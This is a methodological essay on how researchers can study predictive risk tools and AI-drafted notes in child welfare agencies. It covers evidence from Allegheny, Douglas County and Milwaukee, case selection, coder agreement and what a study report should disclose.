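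The main finding held without almost a third of the entries, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The tool was more accurate than the workers in the original data but less accurate in the new data. An apparent rise in investigations after the tool was introduced also disappeared.

The meaning of "accuracy" was debatable. The researchers counted an investigation as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months. Workers told the researchers they were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a parent under the influence of drugs. The researchers compared judging workers by the tool's targets to judging players at a game they were not playing.

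The original figures show how the gap narrowed, which helps in judging whether workers corrected the tool. Workers screened out 22.3% of all Black children against the imaginary policy and screened in another 13.1% against it, which lowered the screen-in rate by 9.2 points. For white children, they screened out 17.6% and, judging by the totals, screened in about 19.5%, which raised the rate by 1.9 points. Together, these changes narrowed the gap by 11 points.

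Random decisions could have had the same effect. If workers had followed the policy in 45% of cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to nine (0.45 × 20). Decisions made for any reason unrelated to both race and the score will also narrow the gap, so the reduction is weak evidence that workers recognised which scores were unfair.

To look for better evidence, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021, probably on the same visits as the contextual inquiry by Kawakami and colleagues. Some of what they saw fits the idea that workers correct the algorithm's scores. One family had a score of 20, partly because of its long history with public services, but a caseworker wanted to screen out the referral because the child was already in custody. Another case had a score of 11, but a caseworker recommended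 an investigation because of the combination of alleged drug use, young children, truancy and untreated dental problems.

These observations show how workers reasoned in 2021 with the later version of the tool, while the statistics cover decisions made three to five years earlier. The interviewers also showed workers figures on the racial gap before asking how they used the tool to make fair decisions. This encouraged workers to find reasons for a result they had just learned about, although one supervisor resisted and called the reduction in the gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

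The county may hold better evidence of workers' reasons, recorded when they made the decisions. The tool gave a mandatory flag to children with a placement score of 18 or more. Supervisors screened out 21.0% of these children and had to document why. A researcher could code those explanations without knowing the family's race, then check whether some reasons were more common for Black children. The explanations would still be what supervisors chose to put on file, but they would not have written them in response to a graph.

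### Decisions made with faulty scores

A software fault let researchers see what workers did when the score was wrong. From August 2016 to December 2017, some of the Allegheny tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the score. Workers could still see the correct history in the county's data system.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The data covered 11,802 referrals over which staff had some discretion. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and about 30% of the others. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

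Workers also seemed to resist scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that displayed the mandatory flag, but only 57% of those that displayed it in error.

The same researchers later qualified this second result (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They used a regression that controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, and found only 41 referrals with a mistaken flag. If the 57% came from about that many referrals, its margin of error would be around 15 percentage points either way, wide enough to include 66%.

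The new analysis also gave weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. The odds of investigation were about 2.4 times as high for referrals with a mistaken flag as for comparable referrals without one (coefficient 0.895, p = 0.02). The difference did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01, but investigations of wrongly flagged families also led to services less often. The two papers make different comparisons, so both results could be true. Workers may have trusted a mistaken flag less than a correct one and still have investigated some families because of it.

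The finding about low scores held up better, but the errors were not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict them from case details. Families whose scores were too low were also more likely to need services than other families with the same correct score, so they probably differed in ways that a worker would notice.

It is also unclear whether anyone noticed that the scores were faulty. A worker who read the file and never looked at the score would appear in these data to have corrected it. A fieldworker in the office in 2017 could have listened for remarks such as "that can't be right" and checked whether they coincided with errors. Without such observations, the records show only that decisions did not simply follow the faulty scores.

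### The Douglas County trial

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results of the Douglas County trial in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues summarise the results in the study of the meeting transcripts, which all three also worked on. Staff who could see the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. The researchers suggest that staff may have worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily.

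The two changed decisions in the transcripts are best compared with the number of high-scoring reports, because both followed high scores and the trial found its effect among high-risk reports. If about 75 reports had scores, evenly spread from 1 to 20, about 19 would have scored 16 or more. Two changes among 19 reports would raise the investigation rate in that group by more than ten percentage points. The changes seem too few to explain even a slight effect when they are compared with all scored reports, because they affected only two or three in every hundred.

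This estimate is very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for two out of 19 is 1.3% to 33.1%. One of the two changes is also hard to classify, because the team proposed merging the report with an open referral. If the county did not count this as a new investigation in its data, the estimate would fall to about 5%. Changes of mind in meetings are therefore a plausible explanation for a small effect, but the transcripts cannot show whether they account for all of it.

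Some of the effect may have occurred outside the meetings. A supervisor could still overturn a team's decision to screen out a report. If the trial used the decision after this review and the transcripts recorded the decision before it, the two would measure different things. A log with separate entries for the team's recommendation and the final decision would show whether some of the effect came from the supervisor's review.

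The trial could also have underestimated the tool's influence. Staff guessed at scores even when they could not open them. If someone learned that a long family history meant a high score, that knowledge might affect a later meeting in which the team had no access to the tool. This would make the two groups more alike, and randomisation would not prevent it.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of a similar tool elsewhere, covering 4,681 children, in which groups of screeners could consult a score from 1 to 20 for some families. It notes that most children confirmed as victims of maltreatment for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. To test whether a score helps staff find such children, a trial needs an outcome that the agency does not control. Hospital admissions for injuries would be a better measure than foster placements,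 which depend partly on the agency's own decisions.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a 14-month trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors saw a predictive risk score when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, made little difference for others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. Fewer reports could mean that children were safer, or that children in foster care had less contact with the people who used to report their families. The average effects do not show what closer scrutiny involved, but fieldworkers could ask the supervisors.

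The time since a tool's introduction may also matter. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares screening with and without a tool in a large US county, where a technical limitation in the software left some cases without a score. It reports modest effects that faded. Douglas County's recordings come from soon after its tool arrived, so staff may have paid more attention to the score then than they would a few years later.

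Douglas County had a similar limitation, because some reports that arrived after 5 pm never received a score. A researcher could compare them with reports from just before 5 pm as a natural experiment, but would first have to check that the two groups were alike, since teachers probably make fewer reports in the evening and police officers more.

### When workers say they ignore the score

Fieldwork and records sometimes seem to contradict each other. In the following invented example, 15 of 18 hotline workers tell an interviewer that they ignore the risk score. The logs show that the office investigates 70% of referrals with high scores and 30% of the rest. It would be tempting to conclude that the workers are wrong about themselves, but the figures have several other possible explanations:

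| Explanation | Evidence that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Workers and the tool rely on the same facts | Scores calculated for referrals from before the tool arrived |
| The score influences workers without their noticing | Decisions on similar referrals with the score hidden at random |
| A rule attached to high scores changes decisions | A jump at the score where the rule begins, with no such jump before the tool |
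| Supervisors change decisions later | Separate entries for the recommendation and the final decision |
| The interviewees differ from their colleagues | Decisions grouped by coded worker and length of service |
| Workers alter the data until the score matches their decision | A history of changes to the data and repeated runs of the tool |

Shared information is best checked first, because the agency may already have the data. Suppose the researcher calculates scores for the year before the tool arrived, and finds that workers, who could not have seen these scores, investigated 60% of the high-scoring referrals and 35% of the rest. This 25-point gap existed without the tool. If nothing else changed and the two years' referrals were alike, the tool can account for at most the extra 15 points.

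In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found that the correlation between scores and investigation rates was 0.90 before the tool was introduced, when nobody could see a score, and 0.98 afterwards. An analyst who had only the later figure might have credited the tool with a relationship that mostly existed already.

Next, the researcher looks at where the extra 15 points come from. If they come entirely from scores of 18 and above, where workers need a supervisor's approval to screen out a referral, the workers may be telling the truth about ignoring the score, while the approval rule still affects what they do. In a follow-up interview, the researcher could ask, "When did you last want to screen out a referral with an 18, and what happened?"

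The Allegheny regression shows a similar pattern. After the tool arrived, the general relationship between score and decision hardly changed (coefficient −0.002). But workers investigated 77% of the referrals that qualified for the mandatory flag, up from 65%, and only 49% of the rest, down from 61%. The approval rule may explain part of this change but not all of it, because workers investigated qualifying referrals at a similar rate even when the fault had hidden the flag. Most of these referrals still displayed fairly high scores, and Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. Researchers cannot see such a change in a log, but an observer might notice which screens workers open first.

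The choice of interviewees could also explain the contradiction. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had screened calls before the tool existed. If most of the 18 interviewees are senior, they may be describing their own decisions accurately while newer colleagues produce the pattern in the logs. The Milwaukee programme director's remark about new graduates trusting the machine would fit this explanation, although Milwaukee's tools and decisions were different.

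If none of these checks explains the extra 15 points, it becomes more likely that the score is influencing workers without their noticing. Hiding the score at random would be the best test, but the agency might object to withholding information about children who could be in danger. A safer version would hide the score only until the worker enters an initial decision, then let the worker revise it and log both decisions. This would show changes made after seeing the score, though workers may be less willing to change a decision they have already entered.

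### Notes that software has drafted

All these checks assume that a person wrote the notes. Councils in England and Wales are now trying out tools that transcribe social workers' conversations and turn them into meeting notes, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* project. Some also produce summaries, recommendations or documents in the council's own format. Prime Minister Keir Starmer claimed that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork".

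When a social worker writes a note from memory, the details show what the worker thought was important, or at least wanted a manager to read. In a generated note, the software may have selected those details instead. If a council adopts drafting software in March, a topic model may find a sudden change in the notes from that month, even if the social workers' work hasn't changed. A language model used to analyse the notes may also overlook the same kinds of details that the drafting software left out. Researchers should therefore record which notes began as generated drafts, and which product and version the council was using.

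*Transcribing trust* set out to interview social workers, managers and technology leads at councils already testing these tools, and to hold an expert workshop. Interviews are a good way to learn why councils buy the tools and which mistakes staff have caught. They cannot reveal mistakes that everyone missed. For that, a researcher needs to compare the recording of a conversation with the software's draft and the record that the social worker finally saved. These invented extracts come from one home visit:

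| Recording | Software's draft | Final record |
|---|---|---|
| Mother: "Some nights I could walk out, but I'd never leave them." | Mother has considered leaving the children | Mother is exhausted but says she would never leave the children |
| Child, after a long pause: "School's all right." | Child is happy at school | Child is happy at school |
| A fridge door opens | No mention | Fridge well stocked |

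The social worker corrected a dangerous misreading of what the mother said, but left in a cheerful version of the child's answer. Someone who compared only the draft with the final record would have seen the correction and missed the other mistake. The social worker could also see the food in the fridge, which the software could not, so a final record that differs from the recording is not necessarily wrong.

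The researcher should compare a random selection of visits, because staff who choose their own examples may remember only the strangest errors. Two people can independently code each difference as an omission, an addition or a change of meaning, and note whether it could affect a decision about the family. The researcher should also time how long the social worker spends checking the draft. If checking takes 25 minutes and writing a note used to take 30, the tool has saved only five minutes.

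Social workers may also change how they talk. One of the project's questions is whether they have adapted their work to suit the tools. A social worker might start saying "I can see there's plenty of food in the fridge" so that the software includes it, which could sound odd or intrusive to a parent. The recording would capture the words, but the researcher would need to observe the visit, or compare it with visits where the tool was off, to understand why the social worker said them.

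This comparison requires permission from several parties. The council has to approve access to all three texts and keep the recordings and drafts, which it might otherwise delete once the social worker has saved the record. The social worker and the family need to agree to the research separately, because agreeing to a recording for the council's notes does not cover a researcher listening to it later. Anyone else on the recording must also agree, or the researcher must leave out what they said. The supplier may need to give permission if its contract restricts access to drafts or logs. An ethics committee should review the plan, including what the researcher will do if they find a serious mistake in a live case. The researcher could do the comparison on the council's own computers so that no recording leaves the building.

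If the council will not keep recordings, a researcher who accompanies the social worker can write independent notes of the visit and compare them with the final record. The researcher will miss some of the exact words, but can note things an audio recording would not capture, such as what is in the fridge.

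## Generalising from one agency and reporting the evidence

Case records can extend a study from the meetings a researcher attended to every case the agency handled, but they still cover only that agency. Whether the findings apply to an agency in another county depends on what kind of claim the researcher is making.

### Three kinds of claim

Evidence from one well-documented agency can establish that a practice occurs and explain much of how it occurs, but not how common it is. In Milwaukee, staff changed answers on the CANS questionnaire to raise foster parents' payments, because the answers determined the payment and staff wanted to keep children in their foster homes. This case cannot show what share of American agencies do the same.

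Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, argues that a researcher can justifiably conclude from a good study of a single case that a practice or mechanism exists. The study can also produce a useful hypothesis, if it is in the right form. "All child welfare agencies inflate their assessments" is a poor hypothesis because the observations in Milwaukee give no reason to believe it of agencies elsewhere. Small prefers the form "When X occurs, whether Y will follow depends on W." For Milwaukee, the hypothesis might be that when staff think a payment is too low, whether they change the answers depends on whether the answers set the payment and whether there is an easier way to get the money. This version includes a reason, and the next researcher can use it to decide what to look for.

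Attending more meetings helps with the first two kinds of claim much more than with the third. Suppose a practice occurs at random in 5% of an agency's meetings. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* meetings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises quickly with *n*, and every further sighting is another opportunity to see how it works.

An estimate for all agencies improves much more slowly, because meetings in one agency resemble each other. If ρ is the share of the variation between meetings that comes from differences between agencies, *n* meetings in one agency are worth only *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) meetings drawn independently from all of them. With an invented ρ of 0.2, the figures are:

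| Meetings observed in one agency | Chance of seeing the practice | Equivalent number of independent meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 54% | 3.9 |
| 40 | 87% | 4.5 |
| 80 | 98% | 4.8 |
| 800 | Over 99.9% | 5.0 |

The last column never exceeds 1/ρ, or five, however long the researcher stays. Eighty meetings spread evenly over ten agencies would be equivalent to about 33 independent meetings. These figures are generous because they assume the researcher picked the agencies at random, whereas in practice gatekeepers decide who gets in.

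Small makes the same point with an imaginary American who is average on paper, a married woman of 36 with a high school education who earned $36,911 last year. Nobody would take her opinion on Turkey joining the European Union as the average American's, and interviewing her for another 200 hours would not help. A researcher would need 278 randomly chosen people to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of a population of 1,000 who hold some opinion. The same number applies to 1,000 agencies, so finding out how many have a practice calls for a survey or administrative data.

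A count from one agency is an estimate for that agency. In 35 of 40 consultations, for example, Milwaukee teams turned to the LPS rating late, and observing more consultations would have made this estimate for Milwaukee more precise.

### Using a case to revise a theory

In *The Extended Case Method*, Burawoy (1998) abandons representativeness as a goal. The researcher starts with a theory, looks for events it cannot explain, traces them to forces outside the site, and revises the theory to account for them. The case is useful for revising the theory, so it does not matter how unusual it is.

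His example is the Zambian copper industry, which he studied between 1968 and 1972, first as an employee in its personnel research unit. Zambia had recently become independent, and official figures showed Zambians steadily replacing white expatriates in senior jobs. Inside the mines, Burawoy found that no black employee had gained authority over a white one. When a Zambian became a mine captain, management often moved his white predecessor into a newly created post above him, and the predecessor kept many of his old powers. The new captain had less authority, got less cooperation from the miners and became harsher in response.

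Alvin Gouldner's study of an American gypsum plant had produced a theory of what happens when one manager succeeds another. Burawoy revised it by separating natural succession from succession imposed from above and resisted from below. He then looked outside the mines for the reason the pattern persisted. The government depended on copper revenue, for example, and expatriates on three-year contracts were less of a political threat to it than powerful Zambian managers would have been.

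The same steps would work in Milwaukee. A researcher might arrive with the theory that computed results reduce workers' discretion. Most interviewees did say CANS left no room for judgement calls, but staff changed the answers until the result suited them. The researcher could revise the theory to say that when a computed result is binding, workers shift their discretion to the information they enter. The outside forces would include the state's payment rule and the shortage of foster homes.

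A researcher with enough imagination can revise a theory to fit almost anything, so Burawoy sets conditions. The new version should keep the theory's core, explain everything the old one did, account for the anomaly simply and make surprising predictions, some of which turn out to be right. He admits that researchers rarely achieve all this. The revised Milwaukee theory predicts that if a tool takes all its data from records that staff cannot edit, discretion will reappear elsewhere, perhaps in requests to override the result.

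Small calls the method only a partial solution. It may well improve a theory, but it gives no grounds for expecting another organisation to behave like the one studied unless the reader already accepts a general model of society. Burawoy's model was a Marxist analysis of class, so a reader who rejects that analysis can learn how the Zambian mines worked but not what to expect elsewhere.

One reply is that theory is unavoidable at this stage. *Theory and Contrastive Explanation in Ethnography* argues that causal knowledge depends on first using theory to define the case. Milwaukee could be a case of child welfare, of a private contractor working under state rules, or of a form that pays out money. Each description implies a different set of places where the findings might apply, and researchers cannot choose between them from the field notes alone. This is a good answer to the charge that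 theory contaminates the evidence, but it does not fully meet Small's objection, because the prediction about uneditable records remains untested until somebody visits an agency that has them.

### Choosing the next case

Small proposes letting each case determine the next. He borrows the logic from Robert Yin's work on case studies and applies it to interviews, treating 35 interviewees as 35 successive cases instead of a small sample. For a literal replication, the researcher chooses a similar case to see whether the same thing happens again. For a theoretical replication, the researcher chooses a case that differs in a way that should matter under the theory, to see whether the expected difference appears. The researcher stops at saturation, when new cases add almost nothing new.

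Applied to agencies, with invented results, a sequence starting from Milwaukee might run as follows:

| Case | Reason for choosing it | Result | Revised idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency where CANS sets payments | Milwaukee | Staff raise scores | Payments encourage higher scores |
| Another agency where CANS sets payments | Literal replication | Staff raise scores | No change |
| Agency where CANS has no effect on payments | Theoretical replication | Staff raise scores to get therapy for children | Anything scarce can encourage higher scores |
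| Job centre where a category decides who gets training | Theoretical replication | Staff move jobseekers into the category | The idea may extend beyond child welfare |

The third case is the most useful because it shows that the first idea was too narrow. A random sample of four agencies might not have included one like it. But the researcher cannot conclude that staff adjust scores in 100% of agencies, because the theory guided the choice of each case. Small also rejects the inference that a theory confirmed in three-quarters of cases is right three-quarters of the time.

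In practice, agencies are much harder to recruit than interviewees. Schwartz, in *Embracing the Crisis of Research Design*, describes the breakdown of planned case selection as an all-too-frequent problem for field researchers. Agencies also take longer to study. An interview takes two hours, but the later Milwaukee study took two years, and at that rate the four cases above would take eight years. Apparent saturation could also be misleading. If only confident, well-run agencies admit researchers, a fifth agency may reveal nothing new because all those that would have done so refused access.

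Researchers can save time by choosing smaller cases, such as a team, a tool or a single kind of decision. A two-week visit may be enough to find out whether staff adjust a score when no money depends on it. Schwartz also suggests rethinking what counts as a case when fieldwork changes the researcher's understanding of the population the case came from. Sending five fieldworkers to five agencies at once would be quicker still, but Small warns that large teams struggle to share early discoveries and change direction together, so their work starts to resemble a survey.

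Studying a series of willing agencies can refine an explanation, but it cannot test that explanation in agencies that refuse access. The researcher should publish a list of the kinds of agency that declined, so that readers know where the explanation remains untested.

### Police and courts compared

A researcher can also design a comparison from the start. Brayne and Christin (2020), in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, draw on fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court in the United States. Christin later summarised how the two differed:

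| | Police | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will be involved | Scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending |
| Main use | Collecting and searching data on possible crimes and suspects, and tracking officers too | Sorting defendants and matching them to custody or rehabilitation |
| Users' view | Not especially opaque | Often mysterious and troubling |
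| Organisation | Strongly hierarchical | Fragmented, especially where judges are elected |
| How strictly staff applied the tools | More strictly | Less strictly |

People in both places justified the tools as more objective and efficient than human judgement. Staff in both feared surveillance by managers, the loss of their skills, and eventually being replaced by software.

The shared fears are easier to interpret. They cannot depend on a police chain of command or on software that tracks officers, because court staff had the same fears without either. They more likely come from something the two sites have in common, such as professionals facing a system that is supposed to do part of their job. But the same fear could have different causes in the two places.

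The difference in strictness is harder to attribute, because the police had both a different kind of tool and a different kind of organisation. Christin plausibly interprets the organisations as amplifying differences between the tools, but the two influences cannot be separated by comparing only two sites, and the organisations also differed in size. Studying a police department that uses a sorting tool, or a court with an unusually strong hierarchy, would help. So could evidence from inside each site. If an observer repeatedly saw officers follow the software only after a sergeant told them to, hierarchy would be the better explanation.

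A finding that court tools are more opaque also has two possible explanations. The tools may be harder to understand, or judges and lawyers may be quicker to object to an unexplained score because their own work requires them to give reasons.

The Milwaukee study has the opposite design. It compares two tools in one agency, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the tools or the rules attached to them. A study of two tools in each of two organisations would combine the strengths of both designs.

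Brayne and Christin also conclude that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation instead of removing it. This is close to the revised theory from Milwaukee. Because it came from different researchers studying different tools and professions, it supports that theory better than another 80 meetings in Milwaukee would have.

### Dating a claim

Findings about software go out of date, sometimes before they are published. Eiermann and colleagues published their Douglas County study in January 2026, nearly seven years after the county introduced the risk score. By then the tool and the meetings had changed, and the county was investigating fewer reports. The screening rate fell by 8–10% between 2020 and 2025 as the county tried to deal with the over-reporting of families of colour.

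Staff change as well. If a workforce steadily loses half its people every two years, only about 9% of the people in a study will still be there seven years later.

Different changes threaten different findings:

| Change | Findings most at risk | Findings more likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| The agency retrains or replaces the model | How often scores surprise staff, and what staff think raises a score | The effect of having to justify an override |
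| The agency changes its procedure | When the score enters the discussion | Which facts staff think the tool misses |
| Staff leave | Trust in the tool, and tricks that colleagues teach each other | Incentives built into forms and payments |

A researcher can make a claim less likely to mislead later readers by including the date and the tool's version. Instead of "Caseworkers ignore middling risk scores," which sounds permanent, the researcher could write, "In meetings recorded soon after the tool arrived in February 2019, screening teams in Douglas County made little use of middling scores from its original version. They were supposed to open the scores after an initial discussion." This wording is clumsier, but readers can check whether each part still holds.

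To identify the version of a predictive model, the researcher should record the outcome it predicts, the data it uses and when it was last retrained. For a tool built on a language model, the researcher should record the product, the underlying model if the supplier will name it, and the agency's instructions to it. Suppliers can change any of these without the staff noticing, so it is worth asking again at the end of the fieldwork.

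An old study can still serve as a baseline. Burawoy took a job in a Chicago factory and found that another sociologist had studied the same plant thirty years earlier. He used the earlier study to extend his own back into history instead of trying to prove its theory wrong. A researcher who returned to Douglas County could do the same, provided the first study recorded exactly which tool and procedure were in use.

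### Coding by more than one person

After the fieldwork, researchers code their notes or transcripts, which means sorting them into categories. Having two people code the same material independently shows whether they understand the categories in the same way. In the Douglas County study, research assistants coded how long teams spent on each stage of a discussion, and senior researchers settled the discrepancies in the assistants' coding.

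Simple agreement rates can mislead when the event of interest is rare, as changed decisions usually are. Suppose two people code 100 episodes for whether a score influenced the decision. Both find influence in two episodes, each finds it in four others where the colleague does not, and neither finds it in the remaining 90. They agree on 92% of episodes. But each of them marked 6%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

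κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.29 is poor. Between them, the coders found influence in ten episodes, but they agreed on only two. They would gain most from rereading those ten together, writing down why they disagreed, and reporting how the count changed.

Agreement between coders is also a limited check. Two people who code one observer's field notes can catch a strained interpretation, but not something the observer failed to write down. If the categories are broad enough, as some in the ADMAPS framework may be, coders can agree perfectly on a label that doesn't distinguish one case from another.

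### Looking for contrary episodes

Researchers should search for episodes that contradict their main finding as carefully as for those that support it. For Burawoy, the purpose of fieldwork is to look for refutations of a theory rather than confirmations. This search takes more deliberate effort in grounded theory, which builds theory from the data, because someone collecting regularities can easily treat an exception as noise. Antoine (2026), in *Sociologias*, contrasts grounded theory's search for regularities with Burawoy's attention to what is specific to a case.

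It helps to decide in advance what would count as contrary evidence. For the claim that scores rarely change decisions, contrary evidence would be any episode in which a team stated a view, saw the score and then did something else. Eiermann and colleagues found two such episodes and described both, so readers can judge how far they weaken the main finding.

Finding no contrary examples is also informative, within limits. If 40 randomly chosen episodes contain none, the true rate in that agency could still be as high as 7.2% (1 − 0.05^(1/40)). At that rate, a researcher would see none in 40 episodes only 5% of the time. "We found no exceptions in 40 episodes" is therefore more accurate than "there were no exceptions".

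### The researcher's role and sympathies

Burawoy is unusually frank about his own part in events. As an employee, he solved a mathematical problem that let the mining industry merge its black and white pay scales without disturbing the existing order of jobs. This helped preserve the racial hierarchy he was studying. He hid the true subject of his research from the companies. Later, he interviewed people on the surface while his Zambian students worked underground. The students handed in field notes but kept their opinions to themselves. When the study came out, company executives used it to discipline their mine managers.

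In *Academic Copaganda*, Vargas and colleagues (2025) ask what role academics have played in shielding the police from pressure by social movements. Few researchers in a welfare office will be so closely tied to the agency they study, but most will come to like the people they sit beside. Child welfare staff in Milwaukee blamed the state, the courts and some foster parents for many of the agency's difficulties. They may have been right, but readers need to know that nobody else had a chance to reply.

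Christin recommends the sociologist Mitchell Duneier's "ethnographic trial", in which the researcher imagines how people who refused to talk would react to the finished analysis. In Milwaukee, the most useful person to imagine might be a foster parent whom staff accused of exaggerating a child's behaviour for money. If the researcher cannot answer that person's likely objections, it would be better to interview some foster parents or to present the accusation only as the staff's opinion.

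### Open data and confidentiality

Small and Cook note that sociologists have recently criticised two long-standing habits of qualitative researchers, anonymising field sites and destroying field notes. Both habits make a study harder to check. A less obvious problem is that anonymity can make a site seem typical. Small describes an imaginary researcher who calls a neighbourhood "The Streets" and places it in a "large Midwestern city". Without a name or a history, the place starts to look like every poor neighbourhood. Leaving a "midwestern child welfare agency" unnamed can have the same effect.

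Child welfare notes describe abuse, illness and addiction in families who mostly never agreed to publication, and neighbours can still recognise an unusual story after the names are removed. Where the law or an agreement rules out sharing the data, as in Douglas County, openness about methods has to partly substitute for open data.

Researchers can publish the interview guide, the blank episode form, the coding instructions and a table of counts without exposing anyone. They can also arrange for an outsider to check the evidence in private. The outsider would sign the same confidentiality agreement as the researchers, draw 20 episodes at random, compare the notes with the published claims and report any discrepancies. Agencies are more likely to accept this check if the researchers ask for it in the original data agreement. It has to happen before the researchers destroy their notes.

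### What a report should state

A reader can judge a study of this kind if the report states:

- whether each main finding is about something existing, how it works or how common it is, and in which population;
- how the researchers chose the agency, and which others refused;
- the dates of the fieldwork, the version of the tool and the procedure for using it;
- how many meetings, episodes and people the researchers observed or interviewed, including episodes in which nobody mentioned the tool;
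- which findings rest on observation, which on accounts and which on records;
- who coded the material, how often they disagreed, and every contrary episode they found;
- who paid for the study, what ties the researchers had to the agency, and who could change the text;
- what evidence other people can inspect, under what conditions and until when.
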